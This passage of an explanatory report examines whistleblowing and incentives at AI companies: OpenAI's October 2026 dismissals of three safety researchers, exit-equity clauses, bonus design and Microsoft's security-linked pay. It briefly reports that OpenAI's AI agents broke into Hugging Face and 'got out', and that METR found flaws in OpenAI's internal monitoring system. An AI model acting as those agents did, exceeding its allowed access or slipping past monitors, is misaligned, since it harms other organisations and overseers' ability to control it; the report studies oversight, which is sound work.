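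Publishing would take the largest developers little extra work, since California already requires them to tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter. Confidentiality is a stronger objection. A company that received two AI safety concerns in a year can't say much about either without helping colleagues guess who raised them. It could give the details to its directors and an outside reviewer, and publish totals over three years. The engineer would learn something even from a short statement. For example, the company could report that over three years staff raised 14 concerns about launches, 11 got an answer before the launch, and five led to more testing. It could add that of the nine people who gave their names, eight answered the twelve-month check, one reported retaliation, and an outside reviewer examined that case.

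## When a dismissal follows a safety concern

Even good statistics can't show whether a particular dismissal was fair. The company says the employee broke a rule, the employee says the rule was a pretext, and most of the evidence is in the company's files. OpenAI has had at least three such disputes since 2024.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Citing the Wall Street Journal, the Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) named them as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on safety and had posted about it for weeks. On September 10, Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of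 what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

Korbak and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the attack. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and Korbak was its technical contact at OpenAI.

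The researchers replied on October 8. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, wrote that they had acted within the company's norms and did not believe they had exceeded their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They denied being the source of a September 1 article in The Information, a technology news site, about OpenAI's Astra model. In the letter and in posts on X, they also described what the company had told them and how they answered it:

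| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, removed sensitive details from materials and kept his managers informed |
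| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes |

OpenAI responded the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to an internal memo that OpenAI gave to reporters, the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

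OpenAI has been less clear about whether the firings were connected to METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the firings to communication with METR. But in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says the mishandling "went beyond" the work with an outside evaluation group, which implies that the mishandling included that work.

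On October 22, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to EconoTimes' summary of the report, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said using it was not the only reason for the firings.

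### Two earlier cases

In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI fires researchers* reported that the firings followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner had worked on the team studying how to control AI much smarter than people. *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* summarises the account he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in which he said he had refused to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign and had written a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity. He also told Patel that the "leak" was a planning document on safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for feedback, after removing what he considered sensitive. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal.

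In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plans to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's stated reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. The executive called the allegation false, and OpenAI said the departure was unrelated to any issue the executive had raised. A reviewer would mostly need to examine the discrimination complaint, including who made it and when.

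Aschenbrenner's case is much closer to the October one. He and Balesni both say they removed the sensitive parts of a document before sharing it, so each decided for himself what was sensitive. OpenAI had more than two years between the cases to write down who makes that decision. It may have done so, but the researchers ask for such a rule in their letter.

### Who decided, and what they knew

Managers can't punish an employee for a concern they have never heard of, so a reviewer has to establish who made the decision and what that person knew. Asking only the executive who signed the dismissal isn't enough, because a manager who resents the concern may have supplied the allegations, and the executive may have acted on them in good faith.

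The researchers' views were public, so the decision-makers in October almost certainly knew them. It would be more useful to know whether anyone embarrassed by the Hugging Face investigation started or steered the inquiry into the three. Korbak says the head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, but the head of safety may not have made the decision, and the public record doesn't establish who did.

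### The order of events

When someone's job is to raise concerns, being dismissed soon after raising one is weak evidence of retaliation, even though it looks suspicious. If a safety researcher raises a concern every month, any dismissal will come shortly after one, whatever the reason for it.

The September dates fit either account. The article in The Information gave OpenAI a reason to look for a leak from September 1, and the researchers' most striking posts came about ten days later. The date the investigation opened is missing. OpenAI's account becomes considerably more believable if security staff began looking for the source of a leak on September 2 and the evidence led them to these three, and much less believable if they began on September 12 with three names and no suspected leak. An outside reviewer could check this in minutes from the first entry in the case file.

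### How the company treated the same breach in others

According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a July petition on pacing AI development, a term that Wang had coined. Since OpenAI could have punished any of them for speaking out, public criticism alone is an unlikely explanation, unless the company wanted to make an example of a few people.

The researchers' narrower explanation, that OpenAI punished close contact with outside safety groups, better fits which people lost their jobs. But the people with the most outside contact also had the most opportunities to mishandle information, so their level of contact is consistent with OpenAI's account too. A reviewer should compare the three with other staff who regularly dealt with outsiders that summer. Suppose 12 people in this group, including the three, used Signal. If the other nine kept their jobs, the reviewer should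 ask what else the three had done, since OpenAI says there was more.

This comparison fails if security staff looked only at the suspects' phones, because they would have found Signal only there, however common it was in the company. The reviewer would need to ask the other 27 employees about Signal too, and promise not to punish them for honest answers.

Wang's case should be compared with those of other people who opened an email by mistake and reported it at once. Many companies would fix the access problem and take no further action. If OpenAI usually does the same, either her account is incomplete or the email was not the real reason for her dismissal.

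### Whether the rule was clear beforehand

OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers write that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. Both could be right. A company can have a clear written rule against sharing sensitive information while its managers know that employees routinely share some of it with METR. Employees who follow that practice regularly break the rule, but no one objects until someone has a reason to enforce it.

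A reviewer should ask for the written rule in force on the day of each disclosure, and for any messages in which a manager approved or tolerated the disclosure. Balesni says he checked with his managers throughout and coordinated his work with board members and top executives. Their replies, if they exist, could support him strongly, but much less so if he told them only that he was "talking to people at METR".

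Because the messages disappeared, neither the researchers nor OpenAI can use them to show whether the researchers shared anything sensitive. Safety researchers may prefer Signal for ordinary security reasons, but a company that expects regulators to ask about an incident has a good reason to want its staff's messages kept. That would justify a ban on disappearing messages, provided the company had told staff about it.

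### Whether the law protected the disclosure

The law probably doesn't protect disclosures to METR. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI says that California law protects whistleblowers who report to the government or inside the company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He knows of no law that protects disclosure to outside safety organisations, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. He also says that this doesn't settle whether the firings were right.

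The researchers could still have a claim if they had made a protected report inside the company. Suppose Balesni had told an executive that a model posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. If he showed that this report contributed to his dismissal, SB 53 would shift the burden of proof to OpenAI, even if his outside contacts also contributed. His published account describes work on industry commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and that work may never have included such a report.

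The public evidence doesn't show which side is right about the reason for the firings, but it does support a criticism of the process. If Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed him without telling him which messages were the problem, so he couldn't have corrected any mistake. The company could have told him the dates of the messages and the rule they allegedly broke without making anything public.

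### Confidentiality and outside evaluators

OpenAI and the researchers agree that outsiders should examine the company's safety work. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". In the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) argue that the firings contradict this promise. They support AI whistleblowers, and their point has some merit, but a promise to admit evaluators doesn't authorise every employee to choose what those evaluators see. A bank has to open its books to an auditor, but it can still discipline a clerk who sends customer files to the auditor's private phone.

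Companies have good reasons for this kind of control. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information in the October case concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. Such details could help someone break in, and an evaluator's laptop is probably easier to attack than OpenAI's own systems.

But an evaluator who sees only what the company selects may not know what to ask for. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and they described the investigation as "brief" in their report. With so little time, it matters a great deal whether someone inside the company can tell the evaluators which logs are worth reading. In a separate three-week pilot, METR found vulnerabilities in an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring system. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the live system, and METR said it had not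 checked the patches. An engineer who knew that a patch didn't work would be in a difficult position if METR asked about it.

### What written permissions would change

A contract between the company and the evaluator, with a matching rule for staff, could settle much of this in advance. It would need at least these terms:

- A list of what staff may share freely, what they must ask about and what they may never share. Logs of the incident under investigation could go in the first group, infrastructure designs in the second, and passwords and model weights in the third.
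- A named person who answers requests in writing within one working day, and a deputy for when that person is away.
- An approved messaging tool that keeps a record.
- A promise that an honest mistake, promptly reported, will lead to a correction rather than a dismissal.
- An escalation clause. If the company refuses a request, the evaluator can take it to a board committee. The company must also tell that committee before it removes the evaluator's main contact, and explain why.

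These terms would have helped Korbak most. An investigator could have compared his messages to METR with the list, and the board's safety committee would have heard about his dismissal beforehand. The terms would have helped Balesni only if they also covered his work with other companies, which a contract with METR would not. Only the promise about honest mistakes would have mattered for Wang, who mainly needed IT to close her access when she asked.

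The escalation clause matters even if no employee is in trouble. Without it, an evaluator who is refused a document can accept the refusal, complain in public or quietly ask a friendly employee for a copy. Asking the employee puts them at risk and leaves the evaluator owing them a favour. US law forbids the officers of a listed company from coercing or misleading its financial auditors, and a contract could give AI evaluators similar protection.

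The researchers want clear rules, but they also want close, informal contact with outside experts, which a strict list of written permissions could end. If anything not on the list is forbidden, staff will stop having the casual conversations in which somebody mentions an odd result. A more generous rule would let staff discuss any safety problem in general terms and require permission only for documents and technical details. Companies might also avoid evaluators who insist on escalation rights, so regulators may eventually have to require those rights.

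OpenAI had a chance to write such terms soon after the dispute. On October 23, EconoTimes reported that the company was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. On November 2, OpenAI announced plans to bring outside researchers into a security project, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). The researchers had feared that their firing would become an excuse to exclude outsiders, and these plans are some evidence against that. They don't show whether METR will get as much access as before, or whether employees will feel free to talk to it.

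### What colleagues learn from an unresolved case

Most employees will never see the case file, but they still have to decide whether to raise their own concerns. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the company punishes people who speak up. If it does, the engineer's chance of retaliation is 20%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 1%. Overall, the chance is

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%

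Then the company fires a colleague who had raised concerns, and the two sides give different reasons. The engineer thinks such an event is three times as likely at a company that punishes people. By Bayes' rule, the 10% becomes 25%, and the chance of retaliation rises to

0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 1% = 5.75%

The engineer still thinks the company is probably innocent, but with $2 million of equity at stake, the expected loss from raising a concern has risen from $58,000 to $115,000.

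In the same week, on September 29, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two employees had emailed top executives about security months before OpenAI's AI agents got out. The executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release its models on time. An engineer who read both stories had reason to think that reporting a concern would be riskier and achieve less.

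An innocent company therefore has a lot to gain from an outside review that staff trust. If the engineer thinks a reviewer is four times as likely to clear an innocent company as a guilty one, a finding in the company's favour lowers the engineer's estimate of the chance of retaliation to about 2.5%, slightly below where it started. A review by the company's own lawyers would lower it much less, because staff would expect them to clear the company whether or not it was guilty.

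Companies usually cite privacy as the reason for not publishing the details, and it is a good reason if the employee wants them kept private. In October, NPR quoted Balesni inviting OpenAI to write to the three directly with any specific concerns. The company could have gone further and asked them to agree to an outside review with a published summary. Even a refusal would have given their colleagues some information.

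A company can also limit the damage before the dispute is settled. The researchers say their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. The researchers have an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey that could confirm it, but the fear would be reasonable for anyone who works with METR and doesn't know what Korbak did wrong. OpenAI could tell those employees what they may send to METR, and through which app, without revealing anything about the people it dismissed.

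## Reviewing pay, equity and promotion for what they discourage

An employee can lose money by raising a concern even if nobody retaliates. If a bonus depends on launching by June 30 and a concern moves the launch to July 10, the employee loses the bonus under a rule that long predates the concern. A ban on retaliation doesn't help, because nobody has treated the employee badly. An incentive review looks for rules like this one by systematically checking what pay, equity, promotion and deadlines reward and punish.

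### The review in five steps

Someone outside the launch teams should run the review, with access to pay records and a director to report to.

1. List every reward and penalty that touches a launch decision. Bonus plans and promotion criteria are the obvious places to look. Equity agreements, the rules on who may sell shares, exit paperwork and contractors' renewal terms are easier to forget.
2. For each item, ask what happens to a person who delays the launch with a valid concern. "Valid" should mean specific and raised in good faith, whatever the tests later find.
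3. Estimate the cost by multiplying the amount at stake by the change in the chance of getting it.
4. Change the rules that cost the most.
5. Check again after one pay cycle, using what people actually received.

The table below shows what the third step might produce for the engineer whose manager stopped a ten-day test on day four. All the numbers are invented. The engineer has already earned the vested shares and will get the unvested shares only by staying.

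| Item | Effect of delaying the launch | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 bonus for an on-time launch | Chance of getting it falls from 90% to 60% | $12,000 |
| Promotion worth $100,000 over the next few years | Chance falls from 50% to 40%, because promotion committees count launches | $10,000 |
| $600,000 of unvested shares | Chance of dismissal rises by one percentage point | $6,000 |
| $1 million of vested shares | The delay lowers the share price by 0.2% | $2,000 |

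The total is $30,000, so a company that fixed only the bonus would remove 40% of the problem. The promotion figure is the least certain, but the reviewer can improve it by reading the files from the last 20 successful promotions. If 18 of those people were praised for a launch and none for catching a problem, staff have probably noticed the pattern.

In the earlier comparison of costs, the $12,000 counts as part of the effort of reporting, because the engineer bears it however well the company behaves. If reporting has a one in ten chance of getting the tests restarted, the engineer must value restarting them at $120,000 more than before for reporting to be worthwhile.

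The reviewer should fill in the same table for the manager, who decides whether the tests restart. If the manager has a $100,000 bonus tied to the same launch date, a concern costs the manager $30,000. This may do more damage than the engineer's $12,000 loss, because it lowers the chance that speaking up achieves anything.

### Three repairs for the $40,000 bonus

The company could remove the date condition and pay the engineer $36,000 whenever the launch happens, which equals the average value of the old bonus (0.9 × $40,000). An engineer whose concern delayed the launch would then lose none of the money. The company would also have to pay if the launch were cancelled, or engineers who raise the most serious concerns could still lose the full amount. People would have one less reason to hurry, and some launches will slip for no good reason. Managers can restore the deadline pressure through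 performance ratings, so the reviewer should check whether people on late launches get worse ratings.

Another fix is to pay for the quality of the safety review. Suppose half the bonus still depends on the date and the other half on an independent assessor's view of the safety work. The engineer now loses 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000 on the date, but gains $6,000 back if a well-supported concern raises the chance of a good assessment from 50% to 80%. If the assessor counts concerns, people will raise trivial ones, and if the assessor counts completed tests, people will run easy ones. The assessor can make this gaming harder by rereading a random sample of the work six months later, when it is clearer what the team missed, but that is slow and expensive.

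Or the company could keep the bonus tied to the deadline but still pay it when a concern causes the delay. An independent reviewer would check that the concern was specific and raised in good faith, and if so, everyone would get the bonus. If the reviewer accepts 80% of such concerns, the engineer's expected loss falls from $12,000 to $2,400.

The shield tempts a team that is already late to look for a concern. If the team is certain to miss its date, each member can raise their expected bonus from nothing to $32,000 by finding one. The company can close this loophole by basing the bonus on the last forecast, made before the concern was raised, of the team's chance of launching on time. A team with a 90% chance would get 90% of the bonus, and a team with no chance would get nothing. This raises the honest engineer's expected loss to $3,360, which seems acceptable. The forecaster shouldn't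 have a bonus at stake, because that would be a reason to forecast 100% every time.

Bonus protection also has to cover the whole team. If only the person who raised the concern gets a bonus, anyone who sees the payroll can identify an anonymous reporter. The other 19 people on a team of 20 would still lose $12,000 each, which would give them a good reason to resent whoever spoke up.

A sensible combination is to remove the date condition for people who test models and shield the bonuses of everyone else, who may have legitimate reasons to hurry. Paying people for good safety reviews is the most attractive idea in principle, but the company must be able to measure how good the reviews are.

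### Why a bonus for speed can be worse than no bonus

In the standard economic model of this problem, from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), employees divide their effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. Tying pay closely to measured work draws effort away from unmeasured work, even if the employee is honest and hard-working. The paper's first example is paying teachers for their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't capture.

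When the employer can measure one task and not the other, the best bonus rate for the measured task is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + ρσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the equivalent for the unmeasured task. The C terms describe how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome. C₁₂ is positive when the tasks compete, meaning that more work on one makes the other harder to fit in. The denominator lowers the bonus if the employee dislikes risk (ρ) and the measurement is noisy (σ₁²).

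Launch dates are easy to measure, so we can set the noise to zero, which makes the denominator 1. Suppose an extra hour spent on shipping is worth $100 to the company, an extra hour spent on safety is worth $150, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5. The best bonus rate is then 100 − 150 × 0.5 = $25 for an hour's worth of progress towards the launch. If the tasks didn't compete, it would be $100. If an extra hour spent on safety were worth more than $200, the best rate would be negative, so in theory the company should charge people for progress towards the launch.

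The model also explains why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing a renovation on time, although delays are common and frustrating. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without care that nobody can measure, a fixed payment is best, even when the builder doesn't mind risk. The paper mentions another possible reason, which is that homeowners keep changing the design and so would make a deadline meaningless. Commercial construction contracts often do reward punctuality, which the paper attributes to buyers being able to specify and monitor quality. An AI launch is more like a home renovation, because everyone can see whether the model came out on June 30, but there is no agreed measure of whether the testing was good enough.

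The model assumes that people will do some unmeasured work without a bonus because they like working up to a point. This is plausible for safety researchers but less so for an exhausted team the night before a launch. The model also treats safety work mainly as competing with other work for time. But a safety concern can stop the launch outright, so the case against a bonus for launching on time is probably stronger than the formula suggests.

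Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend separating tasks by how easy they are to measure. One person would do the measurable work, with pay tied closely to results, and another would do the rest for a mostly fixed wage. An AI company following this advice would have different engineers ship the model and test it. But a separate tester may know less about the model and be easier to ignore.

### Evidence from bonuses for low injury rates

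Many factories and building sites pay workers bonuses for having few injuries. The evidence that these bonuses suppress reports is weaker than people often claim. *Better OSHA Guidance Needed on Safety Incentive Programs* (2012), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), distinguishes programmes that reward low rates of reported injuries from those that reward behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard. It estimates that 22% of US manufacturers had rate-based programmes in 2010.

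Several of the experts GAO interviewed thought rate-based bonuses discourage reporting, especially when a whole team loses its reward because of one injury. But this had barely been tested. GAO found only two studies that tested whether incentives affect reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one covered rate-based bonuses, and it relied on what nurses remembered about reporting in their workplaces.

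The most famous case is BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers and injured 180 in March 2005. The refinery had tied bonuses to low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. This is a good reason to worry about such bonuses, but we can't tell from one refinery how much the bonuses discouraged reporting and how much the fear did.

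Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) later surveyed 1,020 apprentices in and around Chicago and St. Louis for *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*. Where employers disciplined injured workers or threatened to, 24% of apprentices said their site reported injuries always or most of the time, compared with 48% elsewhere. Where employers offered individual rewards for avoiding injury, the figure was 56%, compared with 45% elsewhere.

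These results do not show that injury bonuses encourage reporting, because sites with rewards were also more likely to coach workers on safety and may have been better run in general. One carpenter described the opposite effect: "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days." The punishment result is based on only 70 apprentices, but the difference is large. The apprentices mentioned the speed of work more often than anything else that affected safety, which resembles complaints from AI companies.

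Better evidence of hidden injuries comes from agriculture. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes a study in which insurance premiums gave farmers a financial reason to make fewer claims. Total claims fell, but claims for injuries that kept someone off work for 30 days or more did not. Serious injuries are hard to hide, so this suggests that at least some of the fall came from farmers reporting fewer injuries.

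Bonuses are only one reason workers stay silent. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 US studies, in which 20% to 91% of workers did not report their injuries or illnesses. Their reasons included fear, the time reporting takes, not knowing how to report, and thinking that the injury was minor or part of the job. Removing a bad bonus would leave most of these reasons in place.

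An AI company that paid managers for having no safety incidents, or no open concerns on launch day, would be offering a rate-based bonus. This is probably riskier than an injury bonus, because a concern is much easier to hide than a serious injury. Customers can create the same pressure by accident. GAO found rate-based programmes at 38% of contract manufacturers whose customers had asked for their injury rates, compared with 13% of those whose customers hadn't. A customer who wants to know whether an AI supplier is safe should therefore ask what the supplier did about the last few concerns raised there, rather than how many it had.

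### Whether cash rewards bring worse reports

A company or a government could pay people for speaking up, as well as removing penalties for it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The False Claims Act lets private citizens sue companies that defraud the federal government, and gives those citizens part of the money recovered.

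*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care and 14% in other industries. False Claims Act rewards are often available in health care because the government pays many of the bills. The paper found no evidence that the stronger rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap.

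*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) partly avoided this problem by comparing US courts that were more and less favourable to people suing under the act. Where the expected reward was higher, people filed more lawsuits, and the government joined or settled a larger share of them. That share should have fallen if the money had mainly attracted bad cases.

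A remaining worry is that payment weakens people's sense of duty. In survey experiments, Feldman and Lobel (*The Incentives Matrix*, 2010) found that offering money could sometimes reduce reporting, particularly when people already felt strongly that the conduct was wrong. In a laboratory experiment, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (*Motivating Whistleblowers*, 2020) found that rewards increased reporting and did little damage to other motives. The court data are more persuasive than either study because the people involved were risking real careers.

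These results transfer only partly to AI safety. Fraud programmes pay after someone has established a violation and collected money, which filters out weak reports. The engineer with six missing days of tests has no violation to prove, and there is no penalty from which to pay a reward. A company that paid $5,000 for every concern would soon receive many weak reports. Paying more for worse harm is also dangerous because it gives people a reason to wait. Someone who knows of a small fraud may earn more by reporting it after it has grown, and an engineer could have the same incentive to delay reporting a problem with a model.

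A company could instead pay a modest flat award for early, specific concerns, whether or not the tests later found a problem. People not involved in the launch would choose which concerns qualify. Anonymous reporters could decline the award or collect it through an outside firm. The award is unlikely to change the decision of someone with $2 million at stake, but colleagues would see that the company values such reports.

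### What OpenAI's exit agreements put at stake

At the leading AI companies, equity can be worth far more than a $40,000 bonus. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit paperwork included a non-disparagement agreement, and departing employees who refused to sign it, or who signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity. The agreement banned former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. The news site Vox revealed the terms on May 17, and Willison (2024) reproduces the key passage.

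Leaked documents showed that departing employees had 60 days to sign a general release or lose their vested units, OpenAI's form of equity. In at least two cases, the company sent exit documents that expired after seven days and resisted requests for more time to consult a lawyer. When one person refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its approach and said that people who didn't sign would be excluded from future tender offers, the occasional sales that let staff of a private company turn shares into cash.

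The documents also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion". The engineer in the table above would therefore have risked losing the $1 million of vested shares as well as the $600,000 of unvested ones, so a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of dismissal would have had an expected cost of up to $16,000 instead of $6,000.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he hadn't known about the provision. Business Insider reports that Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023 with his signature on them. He may have signed them without reading closely. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. An incentive review that included exit paperwork would have had a good chance of finding it years before.

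The company changed course within a week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quotes its message to former employees, which said that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units". OpenAI also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

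OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, but the clause could still have had an effect, since most people signed and so gave OpenAI no reason to carry out the threat. It also applied to people whose opinions outsiders relied on. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online list of former staff who might still be bound by non-disparagement terms, removed Beth Barnes, then head of research at METR, after she reported that OpenAI had recently released her from hers. Two years later, METR examined OpenAI's Hugging Face attack.

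### Contracts at AI companies since 2024

AI companies rarely publish their employment contracts, so most of the evidence comes from their policies and from disputes. The clearest promise is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns about it. Any non-disparagement clause it does offer must still allow the person to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

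Anthropic used to include non-disparagement terms in severance agreements by default, though one of its founders said it had never tied them to vested equity. It publicly renounced the practice in July 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Its current promise is still open to dispute, because a former employee could call a remark about rushed launches a safety concern while the company called it a complaint about management. Dropping non-disparagement terms altogether would avoid that dispute.

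At Meta, by contrast, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates the quality of the whistleblowing policy as reasonable but finds that active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermines it. Meta's best-known dispute of this sort is with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical book about the company. Transformer reports that Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting the book. On stage in London in late 2025, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook. The book is not mainly about AI, but Meta's treatment of her may discourage its AI staff from criticising the company.

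OpenAI's promise covers vested equity, but employees can still lose money in other ways, including dismissal. Transformer points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will and that they could then lose lucrative future payouts. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the company had ended a restriction on vesting for new hires. This reduced the risk for its newest employees, because it is harder to threaten people with the loss of shares that vest sooner.

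The other is control over when people can sell. *'I'm just stuck'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months with about $700,000 in shares. He couldn't sell until the company had gone public and a further waiting period had passed. Nobody was punishing him, and he felt free to say in public that AI companies were overvalued. But the shares were a large part of his wealth, and he thought the price could plausibly fall by half, which would cost him $350,000. A company that can choose who takes part in a sale can impose that risk on a critic by excluding them, without cancelling any shares. In 2024, OpenAI said it expected, but did not promise, that former employees would remain eligible to sell at the same price.

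Illiquid shares can also discourage people from speaking even when nobody threatens them. If public news of a safety problem would lower the company's value by 5%, someone in Ho's position would lose $35,000 by revealing it. No contract term can remove this incentive to stay silent while people hold the shares, though regular sales open to everyone would let them hold fewer.

For a company that wants to settle the rest, a short set of terms in the equity agreement would do most of the work:

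- The company can't cancel vested shares because of anything a person says, or because they refuse to sign an exit agreement.
- Former employees can take part in share sales on the same terms as current employees with similar holdings.
- If the company dismisses someone within a year of a safety concern, their shares keep vesting until an outside reviewer has examined the dismissal, for up to six months.

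The last term gives people who expect to be fired a reason to raise a concern first. The six-month limit caps what they can gain, and the reviewer can end the vesting early if the concern was invented.

### Microsoft's security-linked pay

Microsoft, whose maturity model for responsible AI includes levels for incentives, has tied pay to security more publicly than most large companies. In April 2024, a US government panel, the Cyber Safety Review Board, called the company's security culture inadequate after hackers linked to China read senior officials' email. In May, Microsoft said it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in security. Its president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June that, from the next financial year, cybersecurity would determine one-third of the individual performance part of each senior executive's bonus. That summer, Microsoft made security a "core priority"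 in every employee's performance review, which can affect bonuses and promotion.

For executives, the sums are small relative to their total pay. Chief executive Satya Nadella received $79.1 million for the year to June 2024, just before the rule took effect. Only $5.2 million of that was a cash bonus, which he had asked the board to reduce because of the security failures. If individual performance decides 30% of a bonus that size, security decides a tenth of the whole bonus, or about $520,000. That is less than 1% of his pay, most of which came in shares that gain value when the company grows. The rule may work better as a signal than as a financial incentive.

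The design avoids the main fault of injury bonuses. Directors judge each executive's work on security instead of counting breaches, so an executive who reports a problem doesn't automatically lose money. The employee reviews are easier to game, since anyone can write a paragraph about security once a year, and a manager with 15 reviews to finish is unlikely to check it.

Nobody has shown whether any of this made Microsoft more secure. The company has reported a lot of activity, including removing 730,000 unused apps by September 2024. In July 2025, attackers broke into many organisations through flaws in its SharePoint server software that an earlier patch had not completely fixed. A company would count removed apps because they are easy to count, and one serious attack is little evidence of how many there would have been otherwise. Microsoft could run a more useful test on its own records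 by comparing how many launches its teams delayed for security reasons in the two years before July 2024 and the two years after.

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a similar rule for AI safety. Anthropic's scaling policy lists eight governance commitments, including one on non-disparagement, but none concerns bonuses or promotion. At OpenAI, such a rule would have little effect on chief executive Sam Altman. He owned no equity in the company as of February 2026 and earned $76,001 in 2024, according to Fortune (2026), while his other investments had made him a billionaire. The board could hardly influence a launch decision through his salary, so it would need the power to stop the launch.

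## How Microsoft's Responsible AI Maturity Model assesses culture

An incentive review shows what an organisation pays for, but not whether managers leave time for safety work or listen to the specialists who do it. To judge such things, organisations can use Microsoft's maturity model, a set of tables that describe levels of practice. *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (Vorvoreanu, Heger and colleagues, 2023) has a table for each of 24 dimensions of responsible AI (RAI), with five levels: Latent, Emerging, Developing, Realizing and Leading. An organisation finds the level that matches its current practice and reads the higher levels to see what it could improve.

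Five of the dimensions depend mainly on senior leaders and cover culture, policy, compliance processes, expertise and tools. Ten describe how teams approach RAI work and collaborate on it, and nine describe the work itself, from identifying risks to writing documentation. The leaders' dimensions form the base of a pyramid, because a team can do little about safety without the time or the expertise. In a short summary for executives, Vorvoreanu and colleagues say the model is for deciding what an organisation should invest in and how its people should work together, whereas Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard sets goals for individual products.

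### Where the levels came from

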